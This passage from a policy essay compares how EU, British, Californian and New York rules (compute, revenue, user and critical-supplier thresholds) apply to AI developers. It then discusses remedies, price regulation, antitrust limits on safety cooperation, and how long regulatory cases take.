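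The threshold can also miss capable models. DeepSeek's V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Yet V3 was more capable than GPT-4, which most estimates put above the threshold.

The Commission can designate a model like that by decision. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should be able to do this for ESM3, a protein-design model from the American start-up EvolutionaryScale that took only about 10²⁴ operations to train. Compute is a particularly poor guide to the risk from specialist biology models, since a small model trained on the right data could be more useful for making a pathogen than a large chatbot.

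The Commission has been able to enforce these rules against model developers since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set, about safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

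### Ten thousand business users

The AI Act also has a criterion for a model's market reach, which has attracted much less attention. When the Commission considers designating a model, it must presume that the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market if the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, quotes the annex containing this rule.

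Passing the compute threshold normally puts a model in the systemic-risk class automatically, while reach is one of several criteria that the Commission weighs in a decision. Its business-user threshold is the same as the one in the Digital Markets Act, but a developer doesn't also need 45 million end users. The criterion therefore fits Anthropic better than the gatekeeper thresholds do.

Röttger and colleagues think reach creates risks of its own. If a chatbot is slightly biased on political questions, each conversation matters little, but millions of them could shift public opinion, even if the model isn't at the frontier. They consider such harms less severe than those a highly capable model might cause, but almost certain to be happening already. The duties in the Act were mostly designed for the risks from highly capable models. Protecting a model from theft, for example, doesn't reduce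 its political bias.

A model's reach is hard to measure because a company that connects its app to the model through an API may have one account but a million users of its own. Röttger and colleagues propose that app operators report their users too, and that the authority add up each model's monthly users across all the services that offer it. Some people would be counted twice, but the researchers expect the effect to be negligible.

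### Revenue in California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. The law covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue figure.

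The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of the heavier duties, but it excludes few of the companies that can afford such a training run. OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 was 26 times the threshold, and Amazon's grocery sales alone exceed it. The companies excluded would mostly be start-ups that have raised billions from investors but haven't yet sold much. In California, these start-ups would still have to report serious safety incidents if they trained a large enough model.

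The Center for Data Innovation warns that legal definitions of a frontier model may drift further apart. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and lets the Commission change its thresholds, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The think tank wants Congress to order a single definition based on dangerous capabilities, updated as models improve. Such a definition would measure the right thing, but a developer could no longer tell from its own records whether the law applied to it.

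### Forty-five million users

The EU's Digital Services Act deals with illegal and harmful content online. Its heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. TechRadar's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox moved into EU regulatory section* puts this threshold at about 10 per cent of the population. These services must assess the risks they pose to elections, children and fundamental rights, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

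The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, based on OpenAI's report of 159.1 million monthly search users. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the only others in that class were Google Search, with 364 million, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million. The companies calculate these figures themselves, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing their methods.

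ChatGPT had more than enough users to meet the threshold, but the threshold applied only if ChatGPT was a search engine, which depended on a functional test. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) points out that OpenAI had already reported 120.4 million users in October 2025, nearly three times the threshold. The article argued that the Commission should judge a service that writes answers instead of listing links by what it does. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", which counts as a search engine because it responds to people's queries, including by searching the web. Mondaq observes that other assistants that search the web could be next if they have enough users.

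It is less clear how far the designation covers conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission does not appear to have separated the search and chat functions. They suggest the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

A user threshold measures how many people a service reaches, which is only loosely related to market power. Someone who asks one question a month counts as much as someone who asks a hundred, and someone who uses both ChatGPT and Google counts as a user of each. ChatGPT's search function has 44 per cent as many declared users in the EU as Google Search. But Britain's CMA found in 2025 that all the main assistants together had only 5 to 10 per cent as many queries as Google. The CMA's figures are older and cover a different country, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

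Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act. In finance, systemic risk comes from connections between institutions, so one bank's failure can bring down others. They argue that a fairly small model could do similar damage if employers, lenders and public agencies all relied on it and it made the same mistake everywhere. A compute threshold would miss that model and might catch a much larger one that hardly anybody uses.

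### Suppliers that banks depend on

The EU's financial rules come closest to measuring that kind of dependence. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), three EU financial regulators can jointly designate a technology company as a critical supplier to the financial sector and supervise it directly. The regulators worry about an outage at a company that many banks use (Insurance Journal, 2025).

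The EU's financial supervisors made their first designations of critical technology providers to the financial sector on 18 November 2025, the same day the Commission opened its gatekeeper investigations of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. The *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), published by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, has 19 companies. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Nvidia.

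According to PwC Legal, the regulators considered how heavily the financial sector relies on a supplier, how easily banks could replace it, how concentrated the market is, and how much disruption an outage would cause. A competition authority would use much of the same evidence to establish dominance. But the regulators don't have to show that the supplier could profitably raise its prices, and they look at only one group of customers. Deutsche Telekom is on the list although it had 2 per cent of the European cloud market in mid-2025. It could not plausibly be found dominant in cloud services, but its failure could still stop a bank from working.

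An AI developer could join the list once enough banks relied on its model for essential work. But a bank that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud has its main contract with Amazon, so its dependence on Anthropic could be easy to overlook. The rules currently cover the cloud provider but may miss the developer whose model the bank would struggle to replace.

### Regulating the developer itself

All these laws attach duties to a model or service, except for DORA and, in part, the state laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should attach duties to the company. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on researching and developing general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

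They argue, in part, that training compute no longer tracks capability well. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at mathematics and coding than many frontier models because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering. It was almost certainly below the 10²⁶ threshold then under discussion in California. Such models also perform better when given more time to think, and that computation happens after training.

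Compute is also getting harder to count. A recital of the AI Act includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, but Ball and Ramakrishnan list other problems. A training run may fail halfway and restart from a saved copy. A model may go on learning after release, so all the computation used to run it could count as training. A developer may use a large, regulated model to invent a method for training a small one that is just as capable.

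Their other main argument is that some of the dangers don't come from any single model. A developer may let a foreign government steal its methods, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. A law that covered the company could deal with all of these. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would avoid the problems with compute thresholds, but it would reward developers for not looking for those capabilities. There is a precedent in banking and insurance, where American regulators often set a company's duties by its size.

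A company could spread its spending over several subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. They accept that a spending threshold would miss smaller developers if dangerous capabilities spread to many of them, but think the companies at the frontier would still need rules of their own.

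The threshold would need updating too, although perhaps less often than one based on compute. Menlo Ventures put spending on model development at $102.5 billion in 2026, so a company spending 1 per cent of that would already be covered. Companies would also have to separate research costs from other costs. A regulator could demand their internal records, but it would still rely on how the companies allocated shared costs.

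California's law is already a hybrid, since a developer falls under it because of a model, but many of the duties concern the company's procedures. According to Lawfare, the American executive branch is considering another version, which would require every frontier developer to join a self-regulatory body with legally binding rules. That would still need a test for who counts as a frontier developer.

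### Nine companies compared

The table shows how nine companies stood on 5 December 2026. "Decided" means that an authority has made a formal decision, and "pending" that it has opened an investigation or proposed a decision. "Likely" and "unlikely" are estimates, and "unclear" means that public evidence doesn't support an estimate. For the state laws, the table shows which companies would owe the heavier duties, which apply only to companies above both the revenue and compute thresholds.

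| Company | AI Act: 10²⁵ operations | AI Act: 10,000 business users | State laws: $500 million and 10²⁶ operations | Digital Services Act: 45 million users | DORA: critical supplier | Proposal: $1 billion on research | Dominance, gatekeeper or SMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Likely | Likely | Likely | Decided: ChatGPT (August 2026) | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely before 2028 |
| Anthropic | Likely | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
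| Google | Likely | Likely | Likely | Decided: Search (April 2023) | Decided (November 2025) | Likely | Decided: gatekeeper (2023); SMS in search (October 2025) |
| Microsoft | Likely | Unclear | Unclear | Decided: Bing (April 2023) | Decided (November 2025) | Likely | Decided: gatekeeper (2023). Pending: gatekeeper for Azure; SMS in business software |
| Amazon | Likely | Unclear | Unclear | Decided: its store (April 2023) | Decided (November 2025) | Likely | Decided: gatekeeper (2023). Pending: gatekeeper for AWS |
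| Meta | Likely | Unclear | Likely | Decided: Facebook (April 2023) | Unlikely | Likely | Decided: gatekeeper (2023). Pending: dominance in messaging |
| Nvidia | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Pending: US and Chinese investigations |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unclear | Unlikely |
| EvolutionaryScale | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

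Google, Microsoft and Amazon meet most of the thresholds, so the choice of threshold hardly matters for them. But they are often listed for something other than AI. The Digital Services Act covers Amazon because of its online store, and Google's gatekeeper status doesn't extend to its cloud. Microsoft's reach among businesses is unclear because the AI Act counts users separately for each model, and many of Microsoft's customers use OpenAI's models through Microsoft.

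Anthropic meets the tests for capability and spending but none of those for market power, although businesses spend more on its API than on any other company's. That lead is recent, and the Digital Markets Act's user counts leave out most of the people Anthropic reaches through other companies' products.

### Where the tests disagree

Nvidia is the clearest example of a company that a threshold may catch for the wrong reason. It has the largest share of any company in the table, in chips, but it also trains open models. In 2024 it released Nemotron-4 340B, which has 340 billion parameters and which it trained on about 9 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took

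6 × 340 billion × 9 trillion ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The AI Act could therefore require Nvidia to assess the risks of an old model that few people use, though Nvidia has extra time because it released the model before the duties began in August 2025. The Act does not cover how Nvidia allocates scarce chips among competing developers, which is the problem that competition authorities are investigating. Any threshold based on models would miss this problem. A threshold based on research spending could cover Nvidia, but it would also miss the problem because the rules would concern the safety of Nvidia's AI research.

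The opposite case is a developer with a very capable model and hardly any customers. Market-power tests rightly exclude it, because customers who dislike its terms can go elsewhere. But a regulator worried about cyberattacks or pathogens has no reason to wait until the developer is popular. Training compute is the most useful test for that regulator, despite its faults, because it can be applied before anyone has bought the model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the best case for compute as a first filter, in which the regulator tests every model above the threshold and restricts only those that turn out to be dangerous. This answers the complaint that the threshold is too broad, but it would still miss small, capable models like o1-mini.

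Open-weight models are the hardest to fit into any of these tests. Because many companies can host the same model, there is no seller with market power to designate, and the developer may earn nothing from the hosts. User thresholds also fail because the model's users are split among hosts. If 40 hosts each had 300 European business customers for one model, the model would have 12,000 in total, above the AI Act's threshold of 10,000, but each host would be far below it. Röttger and colleagues' method of adding up users across hosts would solve this, except that it would miss customers of hosts too small to report and people who run the model on their own machines.

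The AI Act avoids part of the difficulty by putting its duties on the developer, whoever hosts the model. Arab 48 reports that the Commission's requests in August also went to Chinese companies, and that an open licence doesn't excuse the developer of a systemic-risk model from the extra duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, but that would do little about copies already downloaded.

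## What could regulators require, and would they be in time?

A cloud company might deliver new accelerators to its own AI team first and make a rival developer wait three months for the same chips. A chatbot asked for a hotel might recommend its owner's booking service ahead of better ones. Thresholds based on training compute don't address either practice. An authority that relies on market power might act on both, but its options depend on the kind of finding it has made.

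### What each finding allows

An authority that proves an abuse under Article 102 can order the company to stop and can fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The order has to match the abuse. The Commission's interim order about WhatsApp, for example, gives rival assistants access to one of Meta's interfaces but leaves Meta free to promote its own assistant on Facebook. A company can also offer commitments to close a case, as Microsoft did in 2025 over selling the chat program Teams together with its office software. In the chip example, the developer would first have to convince the authority that the cloud company was dominant in accelerator capacity.

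Foo, in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*, names three duties that a designated cloud would face under the Digital Markets Act: interoperability, data portability and limits on favouring its own services. These duties fit a chatbot better than a cloud.

The first duty forbids a gatekeeper from ranking its own products above similar ones from other companies. If the Commission designated ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, this duty would settle the hotel complaint. But it does not cover a queue for chips, because the Act defines ranking as prominence in places such as marketplaces, social networks, assistants and search results.

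The interoperability rule in Article 6(7) of the Act requires gatekeepers to give other companies the same access to hardware and software features as their own services get, free of charge. As worded, it covers operating systems and virtual assistants. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* that the Commission is examining whether it could also apply to clouds. Extending it to clouds would be the most valuable change for AI developers, because "the same hardware features" might then include the newest accelerators.

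Data portability would make switching providers easier for a bank with years of records on AWS, and for someone whose chatbot has learned their preferences over a year of conversations. It would do little for a developer that rents accelerators, since the difficulty of moving data rarely stops it from switching.

The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking these duties. By November 2026 it had fined three companies, according to The Business Times: Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million and Google a total of €890 million. All three fines were far below the maximum.

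In Britain the CMA writes rules for each designated company. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists two binding tools it can use after a designation: conduct requirements, which govern how the company behaves, and pro-competition interventions, which can change the market more deeply. In June 2026 the CMA required Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI features and to be more open about how it ranks search results, The Indian Express reported. A fixed list of rules written in 2022 would not have included the requirement on publishers' content.

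According to The Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026), the CMA stresses that a designation does not imply wrongdoing. The CMA could therefore write a rule about chip deliveries before any cloud company had delayed a delivery. It would first have to designate the company in cloud services, which it has so far chosen not to do.

American utility law has the most direct remedy for the chip complaint. The equal-access rule that Narechania and Sitaraman propose would forbid the delay whatever the cloud company's market share. In a shortage, though, the regulator would have to decide what equal treatment means. If customers want 100 chips and 60 are available, the cloud company could give each customer 60 per cent of what they asked for, or serve those who signed up first. The second rule would favour OpenAI and Anthropic, whose contracts run for years. A law separating cloud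 businesses from model businesses would remove the motive for favouritism, but it would also end the savings from owning both.

| Legal route | Late chips for a rival developer | A chatbot that favours its owner's services |
|---|---|---|
| Order to end an abuse | Possible if the cloud company is dominant in accelerator capacity | Possible if the chatbot is dominant |
| Digital Markets Act | Doubtful unless Article 6(7) extends to clouds | Forbidden if the Commission designates the chatbot as an assistant |
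| British conduct requirement | Possible after a designation in cloud services | Possible after a designation in assistants |
| American equal-access law | Forbidden, but Congress has passed no such law | Forbidden only if the law also covers apps |

### The case against price and quality rules

Utility regulators usually control prices and quality as well as access. Goldstein and Salib think this kind of regulation would be a disaster for AI models, even if, contrary to their view, the market tends towards monopoly. Under utility regulation, the government accepts one dominant supplier and either sets its quality standards or asks companies to bid to meet a government specification. Either way, someone has to know in advance what a good model will look like. Leading researchers disagree deeply about that, so Goldstein and Salib would let many companies make large bets, most of which will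 fail. They think the gains from this outweigh the cost of training several similar models, although they don't measure either.

They also doubt that a public alternative would help. Private companies already compete fiercely for engineers and chips, and Meta reportedly offered some researchers pay packages of $100 million. A government laboratory would have to match such offers or do without those researchers, and its spending might replace private investment without adding to the total. They would support a public laboratory that pursued a goal companies were likely to neglect. A public data centre would have a similar problem during a chip shortage, because the accelerators the government bought would be unavailable to other buyers.

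Narechania and Sitaraman also favour cooperative governance, in which a developer's profits go to its users. Goldstein and Salib reply that the developers are spending all their profits on research, so there are none to share yet.

This is a strong case against setting the price of Claude or ChatGPT, but not against requiring equal access. Goldstein and Salib deliberately exclude chips, cloud computing and the effects of owning several layers from their analysis, and they call the chip and cloud markets substantially more concentrated than the market for models. A rule requiring Google to deliver chips to Anthropic on time would not require any official to predict the future of AI research. It might help more companies place the large bets that Goldstein and Salib want.

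### When cheaper apps are worse apps

Price competition can also backfire in the market for apps built on a model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one developer that sells access to two competing companies. Its example is legal assistants, since Harvey and Thomson Reuters have both adapted OpenAI's models with their own legal data, a process called fine-tuning. The developer charges for fine-tuning and for answering requests.

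The developer first sets its two prices. Each app company then decides how much data to use for fine-tuning, which determines the quality of its app, and finally sets its own price. Demand for app i, when the rival app is j, is

dᵢ = 1 − pᵢ − θₚ(pᵢ − pⱼ) + qᵢ + θ_q(qᵢ − qⱼ)

An app's price is p and its quality is q. The parameter θₚ measures how readily customers switch to the other app when it is cheaper, and θ_q measures how readily they switch when it is better. A regulator can raise θₚ by making prices easier to compare, and θ_q by punishing false claims about what an app can do.

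Stronger price competition (a higher θₚ) lowers app prices. Each app company then earns less from the customers a better app would attract, so it spends less on fine-tuning and quality tends to fall. The developer partly offsets this by making fine-tuning cheaper. Whether consumers gain overall depends on the cost of fine-tuning. If an app uses V units of data, preparing them costs the app company c_V × V², and the computation costs the developer c_F × V². Consumers gain if c_F + 2c_V is above a certain level and lose if it is below.

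Solving the model with illustrative values shows the difference. Suppose the unadapted model has a quality of zero, θ_q is 0.1, and a regulator doubles θₚ from 0.5 to 1. Consumer surplus is the value customers get beyond what they pay.

| Cost coefficients (c_F and c_V) | App price | App quality | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.25 | 1.12 → 1.04 | 0.89 → 0.78 | Falls by 6 per cent |
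| Both 1 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.103 → 0.101 | Rises by 19 per cent |

When fine-tuning is cheap, companies do a lot of it and have a lot to cut, so customers lose more from the drop in quality than they gain from the lower price. When it is expensive, companies do little of it anyway, so customers pay less without losing much quality.

Stronger competition on quality always benefits consumers in the model, but it lowers the app companies' profits and raises the developer's. Subsidies for computing power always benefit consumers too, but they can be worth their cost to the public only when fine-tuning is fairly cheap and the subsidy is not too large. Beijing already offers AI companies 100 million yuan a year in such subsidies, covering up to 30 per cent of their computing costs, and Shenzhen offers 500 million yuan, covering up to half.

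The results are purely theoretical. Qian and colleagues do not estimate real costs, so they cannot place the legal assistants in either row. The model also has a single developer, so an app company can't switch when the developer raises prices. This is a reasonable description of the dependent customers whom market-power tests try to protect, but a poor one of a business that can choose among Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The most useful lesson for a regulator is to start with rules that help customers judge quality, because these never backfire in the model.

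### Testing, incidents and agreements between rivals

These powers give regulators limited scope to make a developer test its models for dangerous abilities or report serious incidents. An order to end an abuse could do so only if the failure to test or report were part of the abuse. The Digital Markets Act aims to make markets open and fair, and in Britain a conduct requirement must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. The aim of trust and transparency might justify making a designated developer publish test results that customers need when choosing an assistant, but it would hardly justify a duty to delay releasing a dangerous model.

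Utility laws often contain safety rules, so Congress could add a testing requirement to an equal-access law. That law would still not cover a small developer with a dangerous model, but separate statutes such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 can. Goldstein and Salib also want governments to regulate the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that people can't control, but they think antimonopoly rules are the wrong tool for that.

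Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that US competition law may even discourage safety work. Developers may all prefer that everyone test carefully, yet each can gain a few weeks' lead by cutting its own tests short. An agreement among them would solve the problem, but agreements between competitors risk breaching antitrust law. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. That same year, the US antitrust agencies withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000.

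The legal risk depends on what the developers agree to do. Felstead discusses joint testing, sharing incident reports and safety methods, pooling chips for safety work, jointly building models for testing, setting standards, and agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Sharing a method for detecting deception in a model carries less risk because it reveals little about anyone's prices. A joint pause is much riskier because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product, which is close to the output restrictions that courts treat most severely.

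There is little evidence that antitrust law has stopped safety cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, though few details are public. No group of leading developers has announced a binding agreement to pause, but commercial rivalry alone would explain that. Felstead argues, however, that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter a company from cooperating.

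Felstead proposes official guidance, and legislation modelled on existing American laws that protect joint research and information sharing. Guidance on testing and incident reports would cost little and is unlikely to do harm. Protection for pauses would need more care, because three leading developers could use a safety pause to delay a cheaper model. A joint pause would also give an authority good evidence that the developers act as one and are dominant together.

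A statute can avoid much of this difficulty. The AI Act's testing and reporting duties bind each developer separately, so none has to reach an agreement with its rivals first. Felstead credits the Act with improving safety practices in a coordinated way.

### Months to a binding duty

If the European Commission designates AWS and Azure at the end of December 2026, they will have six months to comply, until the end of June 2027. That is about 19 months after the Commission opened the cases. New duties written specifically for cloud services would take longer.

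Britain's fastest case, on Google's search service, took 17 months. The CMA opened it in January 2025, designated Google that October and imposed conduct requirements in June 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* (2026). Cloud customers have waited much longer, and the only binding rules now in prospect for them concern Microsoft's software licences. If the CMA designates Microsoft in February 2027 and then needs eight months to write rules, as it did for Google, they will arrive in October 2027, five years after the communications regulator Ofcom began the first cloud study.

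| Case | Start | First binding duty | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU interim order on WhatsApp | December 2025 | June 2026 | 6 |
| British designation of Google search | January 2025 | June 2026 | 17 |
| EU designation of two clouds | November 2025 | June 2027, if the decision comes in December | 19 |
| American case on Google search | October 2020 | September 2025, with appeals pending | 59 |
| British cloud inquiries | October 2022 | October 2027, at the pace of the Google case | 60 |

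The CMA could have moved faster. The trade association CCIA complained, in comments quoted by ITPro, that the cloud inquiry had the power to act directly on Microsoft's licences. On data-transfer fees, Amazon and Microsoft announced voluntary changes in March 2026, eight months after the inquiry ended. If the CMA had opened a designation case in August 2025 and kept to the 17-month Google timetable, binding rules would have followed in January 2027. The voluntary route saved about ten months, but the commitments do not bind the companies. If the CMA returned to its formal powers, the 17 months would start from that day.

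Whether a 19-month case like the EU's is too slow depends on the market. At the latest rates of change, Amazon would lose about five percentage points of the worldwide cloud market in that time and still be the largest provider, while Anthropic's share of business spending on model access would change by 24 points.

Anthropic's revenue has grown even faster. It rose twelvefold, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company's securities filing, which Fortune reported in November. The EU has spent longer than that on its cloud case. Growth slowed to about 47 per cent in the latest quarter, but at that pace revenue would still double every five and a half months.

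Revenue growth doesn't prove market power, but an authority's evidence goes out of date when a market changes this fast. A questionnaire about which models customers consider substitutes might cover models that are no longer sold when the authority makes its decision. The EU and British procedures are therefore tolerable for cloud computing, where the same companies have led for years, but badly suited to AI models.

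### Two kinds of mistake

Acting early and waiting can both go wrong, and the cost of each mistake depends on how easily the regulator can correct it.

Suppose a developer leads its market, and nobody knows whether the lead will last. Duties would cost €100 million a year in compliance and delayed products. If the developer becomes entrenched, its customers would lose €400 million a year, and the duties would prevent all of that loss. After two years the regulator can tell whether the developer is entrenched. The table uses these invented figures to add up the costs over five years, in millions of euros.

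| Policy | The lead fades | The developer becomes entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| Never designate | 0 | 2,000 |
| Designate now for five years | 500 | 500 |
| Designate now and review after two years | 200 | 500 |
| Wait two years, then designate if necessary | 0 | 1,100 |
| The same, with a narrow interim order in the meantime | 40 | 740 |

The interim order costs €20 million a year and prevents half the customers' loss. On average, waiting is cheapest if the chance of entrenchment is below 10 per cent, the interim order is cheapest between 10 and 40 per cent, and designating now with a later review is cheapest above 40 per cent. In this example, designating with a review is never worse than a fixed five-year designation, because the review saves €300 million if the lead fades and costs nothing if it doesn't.

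The example makes waiting look better than it is, because it assumes the regulator acts as soon as it knows the answer. If the regulator opened its case only then, and the case took 19 months, an entrenched developer would cost another €475 million. Regulators therefore have a reason to gather evidence on fast-growing companies before anyone complains.

The interim order may not be available where it is most needed. The Commission's order against Meta required an apparent infringement by an apparently dominant company. Under the Digital Markets Act, interim measures apply only to companies that are already gatekeepers. A developer with a 25 per cent chance of becoming entrenched would probably meet neither condition. The Act's lighter duties for companies that are not yet entrenched are closer to what is needed in the example.

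Reviews are easier to arrange. The Commission must check at least every three years whether each gatekeeper still meets the conditions. A British designation expires after five years unless the CMA renews it. An expiry date forces the authority to justify keeping its rules. Goldstein and Salib quote a textbook's warning that regulation often outlasts the monopoly that justified it. American railways lost much of their cost advantage when lorries spread in the 1920s, but Congress did not free most of their freight rates until 1980.

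Sunset dates also create a risk that the duties will lapse while the authority reopens its case. If they lapsed for a year, the entrenched developer in the example would cost a net €300 million more. An authority would do better to start its renewal case well before the expiry date.

The kind of duty matters as much as the timing. If Goldstein and Salib are right that price rules would slow innovation, the duties might cost €400 million a year instead of €100 million, and designation would have no net benefit even if entrenchment were certain. Legal separation is also harder to undo, because a regulator can withdraw a portability rule in a day but can't easily reunite a divided company. So for a developer whose lead may not last, it makes sense to begin with portability, equal treatment and honest claims about quality, and to leave separation for companies whose position has survived several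 reviews.
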